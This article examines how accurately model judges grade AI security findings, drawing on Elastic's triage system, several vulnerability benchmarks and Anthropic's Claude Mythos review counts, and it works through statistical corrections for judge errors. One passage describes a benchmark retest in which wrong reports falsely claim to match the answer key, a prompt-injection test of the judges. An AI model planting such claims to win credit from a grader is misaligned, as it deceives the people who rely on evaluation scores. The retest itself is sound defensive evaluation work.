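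The agreement rate also doesn't show how often the system wrongly accepted reports and how often it wrongly rejected them. On the 300-report sample, the system's final precision was 68%, meaning that engineers had accepted 68% of the reports it accepted. Elastic doesn't publish the counts, but if the system accepted 30% of the reports, roughly the share that now gets past its analysis, it would have wrongly accepted 9.6% of all reports and wrongly rejected 6.4%. It would have missed about one in four of the reports that engineers accepted. Engineers would have accepted only 26.8% of all reports, so a system that rejected everything would have agreed with them 73% of the time.

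One strength of the check is that the engineers decided on the old reports before the AI system analysed them, so its verdicts could not influence theirs. However, if an alarming description misleads both the engineer and the system, the check counts their shared mistake as agreement. Elastic considers the way a report presents its claims to be the biggest source of wrong triage decisions, for both people and AI.

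Elastic plans to publish accuracy figures from live use, which would solve the tuning problem. But in live use, an engineer reads the system's analysis, posted as an internal comment on the report, before making the final decision. The phishing experiment described earlier suggests that some engineers will adopt the system's mistakes. Elastic could avoid this by having engineers decide on a random sample of new reports before they see the comment. It would also have to finalise the rules beforehand. Even then, the new figure might differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to tuning, because HackerOne, which hosts the programme, now filters reports with its own AI before Elastic's system receives them.

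### Testing EVMbench's judge on altered reports

Peng and colleagues, of Zhejiang University and the blockchain security company BlockSec, avoided the cost of human labels by generating their test cases. They had GPT-5 rewrite the official audit finding for each of EVMbench's 120 vulnerabilities in three ways. The first version changed the finding slightly but still identified the vulnerability. The second changed it enough that it no longer identified the vulnerability. The third was also wrong, but opened with text claiming that it matched the answer key. This version tests for prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through the material it reads.

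| Judge | Valid reports rejected | Wrong reports accepted | Wrong reports with a false claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 | 4 of 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the grader is 99.2% accurate with the two newer judges, meaning that each rejected 119 of 120 wrong reports. GPT-5, the judge that EVMbench uses, rejected 97.5%. All three judges accepted the one wrong report that the researchers consider a faulty test case. Without that case, the newer judges made no mistakes and GPT-5 made two.

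None of these results is a human-checked error rate on real reports. GPT-5 wrote the test cases, and each report was labeled valid or wrong according to the instruction GPT-5 received. The faulty case shows that these labels can be mistaken. The judges' verdicts revealed that error, but they would not reveal one where a slight rewrite accidentally removed the vulnerability and the judges still accepted the report.

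The test cases are also probably easier than real reports. A slightly altered copy of an audit finding keeps most of the auditor's structure and wording, whereas an AI agent describes the flaw in its own way, possibly in half a sentence in the middle of a long report. Peng and colleagues mention an agent that reviewed a contract with a callback that should have accepted calls only from one particular contract but didn't check the caller. The agent reported several other problems but not this one. A judge can easily reject that report. Reports that name the right function but give a slightly wrong cause are harder to judge, and a test built from audit text may contain few of them.

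The retest can still identify judges that are unfit for the benchmark, and it showed that the newer judges accepted false claims less often than GPT-5 did. It can also be used to estimate how a small rate of false matches would affect the scores. Suppose GPT-5 credits every vulnerability that a real report contains, but also 2.5% of those it doesn't. In the benchmark, GPT-5 credited Claude Opus 4.6 with 57 of 120 vulnerabilities and Gemini 3 Pro, in last place, with 20. About 1.6 of Claude's matches and 2.6 of Gemini's would then be false. The weaker system gains more because it misses more vulnerabilities, which gives the judge more chances to credit one by mistake.

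### Crashes that come from the wrong bug

In SEC-bench Pro, an AI agent gets the source code of a vulnerable program and has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers a particular bug. The instructions name the source files, the type of vulnerability and the kind of crash to produce, but not the cause of the bug. The benchmark includes 103 bugs in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and 137 in the Linux kernel.

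A crash is easy for a program to detect, but it may come from some other bug. Lee and colleagues therefore compared three ways of counting successes. The simplest credits any crash. A stricter rule, similar to one that other benchmarks use, requires a crash on the vulnerable version and a clean exit on the repaired one. The third runs the input on the vulnerable version, the repaired version and the latest release, then has a model judge read the results and decide whether the target bug caused the crash. These are the results for V8:

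| V8 bugs credited | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 58 | 42 |
| Crash before the fix, clean exit after it | 18 | 17 |
| Crash attributed to the target bug | 49 | 23 |

Counting any crash as a success raises GPT-5.5's score by 18% and Claude's by 83%. In one of GPT-5.5's false successes, the target bug should have caused a memory error, but the input made V8 stop at a different internal check, and did the same on the repaired version. The stricter rule rejects 204 of 464 real successes across all the tested systems and programs. It makes GPT-5.5 and Claude look almost equal, although GPT-5.5 triggered more than twice as many of the target bugs.

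The attributed counts depend on the model judge, so Lee and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand. They read all 449 of its firm acceptances and confirmed 447. They also read the 132 rejected inputs that had crashed the vulnerable version and overturned 13 of the rejections. The judge had marked another 22 inputs "unsure", which the benchmark counts as successes, and 20 of these were valid. They found no errors in the final scores for V8 and SpiderMonkey, which supports the counts of 49 and 23.

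This check covers missed matches unusually well. The researchers skipped 3,354 rejected inputs because an input that never crashes the vulnerable version can't have triggered a memory error. This is a sensible way to save work, but it can miss bugs that depend on timing and don't cause a crash on every run. The grader tries each input up to three times, so an input that causes a crash on 30% of runs would fail all three attempts about a third of the time, and the researchers would not have read it.

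The paper does not mention hiding the judge's verdicts from the reviewers, who checked the judge's acceptances and rejections as separate groups. Reviewers who know that the judge accepted everything in a group may be inclined to agree, though these reviewers did overturn one in ten of the rejections they read. The paper also gives 469 as the final number of valid inputs, but the corrections it describes bring the total to 480. Its figures for successes are consistent.

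The pooled results make the judge look more reliable than it was in the hardest part of the benchmark. It missed 13 of 464 real successes overall (2.8%), but all 13 came from the two GPT models on Linux. There it missed 7 of GPT-5.5's 106 successes (about 7%), 6 of GPT-5.4's 72 (about 8%), and none of Claude's 54. Without the manual corrections, GPT-5.5 would have scored 102 on Linux instead of 106, and GPT-5.4 67 instead of 72.

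### When two judges make the same mistake

ATOBench tests whether AI penetration testers can still verify a vulnerability when the application gives them misleading responses. Two model matchers judged whether each of the 450 reports concluded that the vulnerability exists, and whether the record of the attempt supports that conclusion. They agreed on the first question for 96.0% of the reports and on the second for 93.6%, with a kappa of about 0.90 for each. An adjudicator model settled the 34 reports on which they disagreed about either question.

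Two judges can agree often and still both be inaccurate. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The matchers disagreed about the conclusion in 4% of the reports, so if they are equally accurate, each was wrong on 2% of the reports while the other was right. Each matcher's total error rate is 2% if they are never both wrong on the same report, but 8% if they are both wrong on another 6% of the reports. They agree on 96% of the reports in either case. The adjudicator can't correct the shared mistakes, because it receives only the reports on which the matchers disagree.

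ATOBench's matchers are likely to make the same mistakes because they follow the same instructions and run on the same model, GLM-5.2. The adjudicator runs on it too. GLM-5.2 is also one of the five models being tested and wrote 90 of the 450 reports. Hiding each report's author doesn't prevent shared mistakes, because a phrase that misleads one copy of GLM-5.2 will probably mislead another. Judges built on different models may share fewer mistakes, although a vague answer-key entry could mislead them all.

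A human security expert also audited all 450 final labels without knowing which model had written each report. This audit could reveal the shared mistakes if the expert didn't defer to the existing labels. The paper's description of its method omits the number of labels the expert changed, which would show how accurate the matchers were.

### Recurring causes of false and missed matches

Vague evidence causes both false matches and missed ones, a problem Chauvin encountered in 2024. He had models search entire open-source projects for vulnerabilities and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare their findings with the public descriptions of known ones. Three security specialists then graded 100 random findings by the same instructions. Claude accepted six. The specialist who agreed with it most accepted nine, including five of Claude's six. The specialist who agreed with it least accepted 16, also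 including five of Claude's six. The agreement rates were 95% and 88%, but Claude missed 44% of the first specialist's matches and 69% of the second's.

The specialists agreed with each other no better than with the judge, with an average kappa of 0.48 between specialists and 0.50 between specialist and judge. Chauvin blames the descriptions, which are often too short to settle whether a finding matches. He rated 100 of them for detail and gave 30 a score of 1 or 2 out of 5. The judge he used is long out of date, so its error rate is a poor guide to how current models perform, but a better model would still lack the details missing from the answer key.

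SEC-bench Pro's results fit the same explanation. Its judge made no errors on the two browser engines, where crash reports give the exact file and line. Lee and colleagues attribute its errors on Linux to less conclusive evidence. Some test runs there failed for technical reasons, and some crashes were of a type related to the expected one.

False matches often come from a flaw near the target bug. SEC-bench Pro's judge wrongly credited GPT-5.5 with three successes on Linux. All three were crashes close to the target bug that also occurred on the repaired version. In EVMbench's retest, the wrong report that every judge accepted closely resembled the real finding. Asking whether the official fix would remove the reported problem can expose such cases, although a repaired program may still contain a second bug nearby.

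Other false matches identify the right flaw but assume the wrong attacker. In an earlier round of SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues ran every Linux input with full administrator rights. GPT-5.5 received credit for 73 bugs that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, but when the researchers reran those inputs as an ordinary user, 49 no longer worked. For GPT-5.4, 43 of 46 failed. Early versions of Elastic's system similarly confused users who break through a permission boundary with administrators who use access they already have.

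Missed matches tend to come from requirements that have little to do with the flaw. The rule that requires the repaired program to exit cleanly rejects a valid input if the program ends with a harmless error code or the test machine runs out of memory. A model judge can also be too strict. Elastic found that its system rejected valid reports of cross-site scripting but accepted too many invalid reports of injection flaws. The judge in the Creed study also tended to be too strict.

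Elastic noticed these opposite errors only when it ran the system on its full history, because its sample of 300 contained too few reports of some types. An overall error rate can hide that an automated grader is too strict about one type of flaw and too lenient about another. A spot check of 100 or 200 findings is too small to measure an error rate for each type, but reviewers who record the type with every error can see where errors cluster and draw the next sample from there.

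## Claude Mythos: what a reviewed sample says about 23,019 findings

The graders in the previous sections had an answer key, but none exists for unknown vulnerabilities, so people have to work out whether each bug a model reports is real and how serious it is. The largest public case is Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic has used since February 2026 to search open-source software. By 22 May, Mythos had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 as real, or 90.8%. That percentage may not hold for the other 21,119 candidates, because nothing suggests that the 1,900 were picked at random.

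### How people review a finding

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produces the findings. Anthropic gives a copy of Mythos a program and its source code in an isolated environment and tells it to find a vulnerability. Mythos reads the code, runs the program to check suspected bugs, and writes a report with a demonstration attack. A second copy then reads the report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting", which filters out minor problems. Anthropic sends the most severe of the remaining bugs to human reviewers.

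Anthropic (2026) describes the human review on the dashboard where it publishes its counts. Six outside firms reproduce each bug, judge whether it is real, rate its severity themselves, and write a report for the developers who maintain the software. Both the model and the firms rate severity as critical, high, medium or low. Anthropic doesn't mention hiding the model's rating from the firms. If they saw it, some of their agreement may be deference, as with the phishing analysts who had seen a product's verdicts.

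The firms' definition of "real" includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports how penetration testers assessed 97 findings from a related Anthropic tool, all rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit for disclosure, 11 genuine but duplicates, and one invalid. By the firms' definition, 99% of these findings were real, but only 88% gave maintainers something new to act on.

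### The counts from April to November

On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had reviewed 198 vulnerability reports. The contractors assigned the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

Anthropic published two overlapping sets of figures on 22 May. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reproduces that day's dashboard, which counted reviewed findings of every severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update, covers only findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, and rated 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical themselves.

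Nearly all of the 1,752 findings are already included in the 1,900, so adding the two numbers would count most of them twice. The exceptions are a small number that Anthropic may have reviewed without an outside firm. If we ignore those, we can subtract the figures for the 1,752 from those for the 1,900 to get the figures for the less severe findings.

| Mythos's rating | Candidates | Reviewed | Confirmed real |
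|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 6,202 | 1,752 (28%) | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | about 148 (1%) | about 139 (94%) |
| All | 23,019 | 1,900 (8%) | 1,726 (90.8%) |

Reviewers had therefore read more than a quarter of the findings with high ratings and about one in a hundred of the others.

The dashboard's later counts are higher, partly because they include findings from other Claude models. The August review counts below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The August candidate count comes from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

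| Date | Candidates | Reviewed by firms | Confirmed real | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,900 | 1,726 (90.8%) | 174 |
| 26 August | 26,153 | 5,008 | 4,576 (91.4%) | 432 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 6,009 (94.2%) | 367 |

The rise to 94.2% is not good evidence that newer findings are more reliable. Between August and November, reviewed findings grew by 1,368 and confirmed findings by 1,433. New reviews can't add more confirmed findings than reviewed ones, so some older entries must have changed. The firms may have reversed some rejections, or Anthropic may have removed rejected findings from the count. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three other totals fell because the company had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, but it gives no reason for this change.

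### How 89% and 62.4% can both be right

The April figure measures exact agreement on severity, while the May figure measures how many findings were both real and at least high in severity. Of the 1,752 findings, 165 were not real and another 493 were real but rated below high. Of the real findings, 69% kept a high or critical rating. The May measure is more forgiving in one respect, because a finding that Mythos called critical and a firm called high counts as confirmed, whereas in April it would have counted as a disagreement.

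The two groups also differed in that Mythos had rated everything in the May group high or critical. Selecting findings this way also selects overratings, because if the model sometimes rates bugs too high and sometimes too low, its highest-rated bugs will include many that it overrated. Reviewers can only confirm or lower a rating that is already at the highest level.

Anthropic's November dashboard shows this pattern in 1,868 findings that both Claude and an outside firm had rated.

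| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm went lower | Firm went higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | 0 |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | 0 | 7 |
| All | 1,868 | 1,643 (88%) | 169 | 56 |

An overall agreement of 88% thus includes a critical rating that is wrong almost half the time.

But a different mix of ratings probably can't explain the whole gap between April and May. If reviewers had confirmed high and critical ratings only as often in April as in May, exact agreement on those ratings would have been at most 69%. Even with perfect agreement on the other reports, overall agreement could then have reached 89% only if no more than about 35% of the 198 reports were rated high or critical. Allowing for sampling error in the April figure, that limit could be about half. Either share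 would be surprisingly low, since Anthropic was sending its most severe bugs to the reviewers.

The November table suggests another explanation, which is that comparisons of this kind leave out many of the downgraded findings. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by then, but the table covers only those on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes reporting critical and high findings, so a bug that a firm downgrades to medium is less likely to reach the ledger soon. The table includes 57 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and the firms rated below high, but there were already 493 such findings in May. Some of the 493 may have since received new ratings or turned out to be duplicates, but most are probably real bugs that Anthropic has not yet put on the ledger.

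If the April sample consisted of reports that were ready to send, it would have had the same bias. Carlini and colleagues don't say how they selected the 198 reports or whether any turned out to be invalid. The table below shows how well the evidence supports each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The May figure counts invalid findings as failures | Anthropic's counts show it (165 of 1,752) |
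| The May group had only high and critical ratings | Anthropic states it for May, but has not published the April mix |
| The highest ratings include more overratings | The November table shows it for critical ratings |
| The firms know project-specific severity rules that Claude does not | Anthropic gives this as the reason for lower ratings, without a test |
| The April sample left out downgraded findings | Inferred from the November data, with no direct evidence for April |

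The other April figure, 98% within one level, is less impressive than it sounds, because it is hard to be off by two on a four-level scale where most findings are high. A program that labelled all 1,868 findings in the November table "high" would be within one level of the firms' ratings 97.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% for Claude. The gap is larger for exact agreement, which is 65% for the program and 88% for Claude. Cohen's kappa for Claude is 0.78.

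### Maintainers lower the ratings again

The firms' ratings aren't final either. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to generally accepting the maintainers' view when the two disagree about severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the security company Echo analyzed 27 published vulnerabilities from the project. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but maintainers and independent scorers upheld only one of those ratings. Of the 27 ratings, 13 were too high and one was too low.

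One of the 13 was a flaw in Temporal Server, which Mythos rated critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, or low, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Another was a flaw in the storage system MinIO. Mythos rated it critical, an outside firm rated it high, and the maintainers rated it medium, so the firm's review corrected only one of the two levels by which Mythos had overrated it.

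Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, compared all the ledger entries that had ratings from both Claude and the maintainers as of late August. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers therefore gave a high or critical rating to at most 56% of the findings that Claude had rated that way. These findings are also a selected group, since a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory. But they suggest that even the 62.4% would be lower if the maintainers' ratings were final.

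### From the reviewed findings to the rest

Anthropic's May update applies the 62.4% to the 6,202 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, rather than applying the 90.8% to all 23,019 candidates. That gives nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities, if the unreviewed findings are confirmed at the same rate as the reviewed ones. In April, Carlini and colleagues had used the 198 reports to make a similar conditional projection of more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

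The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that claims about thousands of bugs were based on only 198 reviews. The number of reviews is a smaller problem than how they were selected. If the 198 had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the 89% agreement would run from about 84% to 93%, which is precise enough for a rough projection. For 1,900 random reviews, the interval around 90.8% would run from 89.5% to 92.1%.

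These intervals cover only the luck of a random draw. Without one, the reviews establish how many of the reviewed candidates were real and leave the rest open. At one extreme, none of the 21,119 unreviewed candidates is real, and at the other, all of them are:

lowest possible share = 1,726 / 23,019 = 7.5%

highest possible share = (1,726 + 21,119) / 23,019 = 99.2%

Neither extreme is believable, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the unreviewed candidates. By November, the firms had reviewed more than three times as many candidates, but the range had narrowed only to 15.8% to 99.0%.

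Echo objects that the 1,900 reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so the 90.8% may apply only to the best candidates. Anthropic's own account supports the point that the sample wasn't random. Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of human reviewers, who work on the severe findings first.

It is less clear whether the unreviewed candidates are much worse. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis as a candidate before any triage. The 21,119 may therefore include suspicions that the second copy of Mythos would have thrown out, which would be real less often than the findings that reached the firms. But a severe bug isn't necessarily more likely to be real than a mild one, and the roughly 148 findings with medium or low ratings held up slightly better than the severe ones. Many of the bugs are also memory errors, which a standard tool can detect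 mechanically when the program crashes. If we apply the confirmation rates in the May table to all the candidates in each group, about 93% of the 23,019 would be real. However, nearly three quarters of that estimate comes from the rate in those 148 reviews, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how the company chose them.

The projection of 3,900 severe vulnerabilities is more sensitive to the order of review, because reviewing severe findings first leaves less severe ones for later. If reviewers started with the strongest cases, the 4,450 unreviewed findings that Mythos rated high or critical would be confirmed as severe less often. At half the rate of the reviewed ones, the total would be about 2,500. Reviewers had confirmed only 1,094, so the true number among the findings Mythos rated high or critical could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

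Garrity doubts the firms' confirmation rate itself, partly on the weak evidence that the August ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). A bug can be real without being fixed, the firms count duplicates as real, and Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one. Garrity's stronger evidence is that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program, accepted only two of Mythos's five findings, one as a vulnerability and one as an ordinary bug. However, five findings from one project, which other AI tools had already searched heavily, don't establish how common such results are.

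Outsiders can't yet repeat the reviews, since Anthropic withholds the details of most bugs until maintainers have had time to fix them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that this amounts to asking for trust. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, so people can later verify that the details Anthropic publishes are the ones it committed to. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can't use it to learn how the company chose them or what the unreviewed candidates are like.

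Anthropic sends some findings without review to maintainers who ask for them. These maintainers had received 1,129 by 22 May, and by November the number of direct reports was 3,225. A record of which reports were real would be a useful check on findings the firms never saw, but the dashboard counts how many reports maintainers have responded to, and a response may be a rejection. The projects that asked for unreviewed findings may also differ from the rest.

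### What a few hundred random reviews would settle

Suppose Anthropic had drawn 300 of the 21,119 unreviewed candidates at random in May and sent them to the firms. The table shows what Anthropic could have concluded from three possible results. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals and adds the 1,726 findings already confirmed.

| Real among the 300 | 95% interval for the unreviewed candidates | Share of all 23,019 that are real |
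|---|---|---|
| 270 | 86% to 93% | 86% to 93% |
| 180 | 54% to 66% | 57% to 68% |
| 90 | 25% to 36% | 30% to 40% |

Any of these results would replace a range of more than 90 points with one of about 10 points or less. The first would largely answer Echo's objection, and the third would confirm it. Random reviews take time away from severe bugs that maintainers need to hear about, but the firms could have managed 300 of them, since the number of reviewed findings grew by about 3,100 between May and August.

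A single sample of 300 would contain only about 63 findings with high or critical ratings, too few to test the projection of 3,900, so it would be better to sample those findings separately. If reviewers read 200 of the 4,450 and rated 125 of them high or critical, the total would lie between about 3,600 and 4,200, consistent with Anthropic's projection. If they rated only 60 that way, the projection would be far too high.

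Anthropic would need to remove duplicates before drawing the random sample, because counting the same bug several times inflates any projected total. In November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries on its ledger were duplicates, according to EconoTimes. The firms would also have to report on every finding in the sample, including those they couldn't reproduce, because replacing a difficult case with an easier one would bring back the selection bias that random sampling was meant to remove.

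## Correcting scores and deciding whether to trust them

In the example with 1,000 findings, the judge accepted 150, so a benchmark that relied on it would report that 15% match the answer key. The experts who read all 1,000 counted 178 matches, or 17.8%. A team that has reviewed only a sample can still get close to the experts' figure by estimating how far the judge's errors shifted the score. But the correction has to suit how the team drew its sample, or it can make the score less accurate.

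### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with a test that sometimes gets it wrong. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model judges. It uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects. If θ is the true share of matches, the judge's acceptances consist of the true matches it recognised and the non-matches it let through:

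observed share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 144/178 = 80.9% and specificity is 816/822 = 99.3%, so

θ = (0.15 + 0.993 − 1) / (0.809 + 0.993 − 1) = 0.143 / 0.802 = 17.8%

The answer is exact only because both rates come from the experts' full review. A team with only a sample has to estimate them, and the formula magnifies any error in the estimates. Its denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts non-matches as often as matches. A one-point error in the numerator becomes 1.25 points in the result when J is 0.8, and five points when J is 0.2.

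The correction also works badly when matches are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide which of 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On pairs with known answers, the model accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 others, a false-match rate of 3.2%. If the model calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula gives a negative estimate for the share of similar pairs, which the researchers replace with zero.

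A grader that compares findings with answer-key entries one pair at a time can have this problem too. If 30 of 2,400 pairs (1.25%) truly match, a grader with these error rates will accept about 4.2% of the pairs. But its false-match rate is estimated from only 3 errors in 94 and could be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to 4%.

### Prediction-powered inference

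Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average over all the findings and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on a random sample:

corrected share = judge's share on all findings + average of (human − judge) on the sample

A match counts as 1 and a non-match as 0, so the reviewer's label minus the grader's is +1 for a missed match, −1 for a false match and 0 for an agreement. If reviewers check 200 of the 1,000 findings and discover 1 false match and 7 missed matches, the average difference is (7 − 1)/200, or 3 percentage points. Adding it raises the score from 15% to 18%.

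The 95% interval is 18% ± 2.7 points. If the team ignored the judge and used only the 200 human verdicts, the margin would be ± 5.3 points. The correction is more precise because the human and the judge agreed on 192 of the 200 findings, so the differences between their verdicts vary much less than the human verdicts themselves. The correction also removes some of the error due to chance in which findings are sampled. If the sample contained 36 findings the judge had accepted instead of the expected 30, the estimated share of matches would be 21% from the human verdicts alone, but still 18% after correction.

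The ± 2.7 applies to these 1,000 findings. For the share the same system would achieve on similar future findings, the margin is about ± 3.4, or wider if errors cluster by codebase. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles clustering by repeatedly resampling whole papers, redrawing the judge's error rates each time, and reapplying the correction. A security benchmark could resample codebases in the same way. The simple margin wrongly shrinks to zero when the sample contains no disagreements, so the team then needs the exact limits from the section on sample sizes.

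Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large random samples unless the judge is perfect. They also examine PPI++, a refined version that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human ones poorly. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best setting of PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to the weighting described earlier for separate samples of accepted and rejected findings. If the 200 checks include 30 acceptances, 29 of them correct, and 170 rejections with 7 missed matches, that weighting gives 150 × 29/30 + 850 × 7/170 = 180 matches, or 18%. A team that sampled accepted and rejected findings separately has to use this weighting.

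### Which sample suits which correction

The table compares the methods on the random draw of 200 findings and on a test set of 100 known matches and 100 known non-matches. On the test set, the judge misses 19 matches and accepts 1 non-match.

| Method | Random sample | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 15% | 15% |
| Human verdicts alone | 18% ± 5.3 | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 18% ± 3.2 | 17.5% ± 2.6 |
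| Prediction-powered inference | 18% ± 2.7 | 24% |

Prediction-powered inference fails on the balanced set because half of that set is true matches, so missed matches are far more common there than in the benchmark. Rogan–Gladen only requires the judge to have the same error rate on true matches in both sets, and the same error rate on non-matches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends choosing how many known matches and non-matches to label after a pilot with about ten of each. For this judge, the paper's rule gives nearly equal numbers.

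But the Rogan–Gladen correction depends on the chosen cases being as difficult as real ones. If the 100 known matches were easy examples and the judge missed only 5 of them, the corrected share would be 14.9%, and the team would conclude that the raw score needed no correction. A random sample is therefore safer whenever a team can get one.

Reviewers' mistakes distort both corrections. If they wrongly call 2% of the non-matches a match, as in the earlier example, the corrected share rises from 18% to about 19.5%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for such mistakes when the reviewers' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. A vague answer-key entry that misleads both the reviewers and the judge would break that second condition. Having two people review each finding is more dependable.

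Newer methods relax other assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version that allows the judge's error rates to vary between parts of the data. That would suit a judge like Elastic's, which is too strict about cross-site scripting and too lenient about injection flaws. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) has the judge give a graded score and uses human labels to calibrate it. In the paper's tests, this method needed fewer labels than Rogan–Gladen, though the paper acknowledges that Rogan–Gladen is more robust when a team can't control which cases people label.

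Correcting the share of matching findings doesn't necessarily give a precise recall. Suppose again that the answer key has 200 entries and no two findings describe the same one. Correcting the share from 15% to 18% of 1,000 findings raises recall from 75% to 90%. But a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points is 27 findings, or about 14 points of recall, so the interval for recall runs from 76% to the maximum of 100%. For a more precise figure, reviewers should start from the entries that received no credit and look for each one among the system's rejected findings.

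### How much human work a judge can save

Correcting a judge's scores requires human labels, and a poor judge may not save enough of them to make the correction worthwhile. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than human labels alone, given unlimited judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, or about 90% when only 18% of findings match. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. In Chen and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena data, with human labels for 10% of the cases, Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++. The judges in that test had a Youden's J of only 0.14 to 0.46.

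*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many cases it grades or which statistical method is used.

Suppose there is no answer key, 90 of a system's 100 findings are real, and a judge classifies 90% of the findings correctly. The judge then makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are false findings. Its verdicts help the correction most if it rejects all 10 false findings and wrongly rejects 10 real ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, and the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44. At that correlation, 200 human reviews combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 200 / (1 − 0.44), or about 360, human reviews alone. If the system and the judge improve at the same pace, the saving in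 human reviews approaches a factor of two but never exceeds it.

This matters most for judges that assess new vulnerabilities, such as the second copy of Claude Mythos that filters the first copy's findings. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how accurate that filter is. If its accuracy is no higher than the share of findings that are real, it can at most halve the number of human reviews needed to estimate that share.

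Grading with an answer key is much easier than finding the vulnerability, so a judge can be more accurate than the system it grades. In the earlier 1,000-finding example, such a judge could replace up to about three quarters of the human checks. Dorner and colleagues observed savings of more than half only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

### Rankings need more than an accurate judge

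Suppose systems X and Y both have 40% recall. The judge detects 95% of X's true matches but only 80% of Y's, perhaps because Y describes flaws in an unusual way. It also wrongly credits each system with 2% of the entries missing from that system's report.

X's score = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 39.2%

Y's score = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 33.2%

System X appears to lead by six points. A team might check a pooled sample from both systems, estimate a sensitivity of 87.5%, and apply Rogan–Gladen to each system's score with that single estimate. This would give corrected scores of 43.5% and 36.5%, widening the false lead to seven points. Using a separate sensitivity for each system would give both their true score of 40%.

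*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09).

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen (true lead 4.8 points) | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
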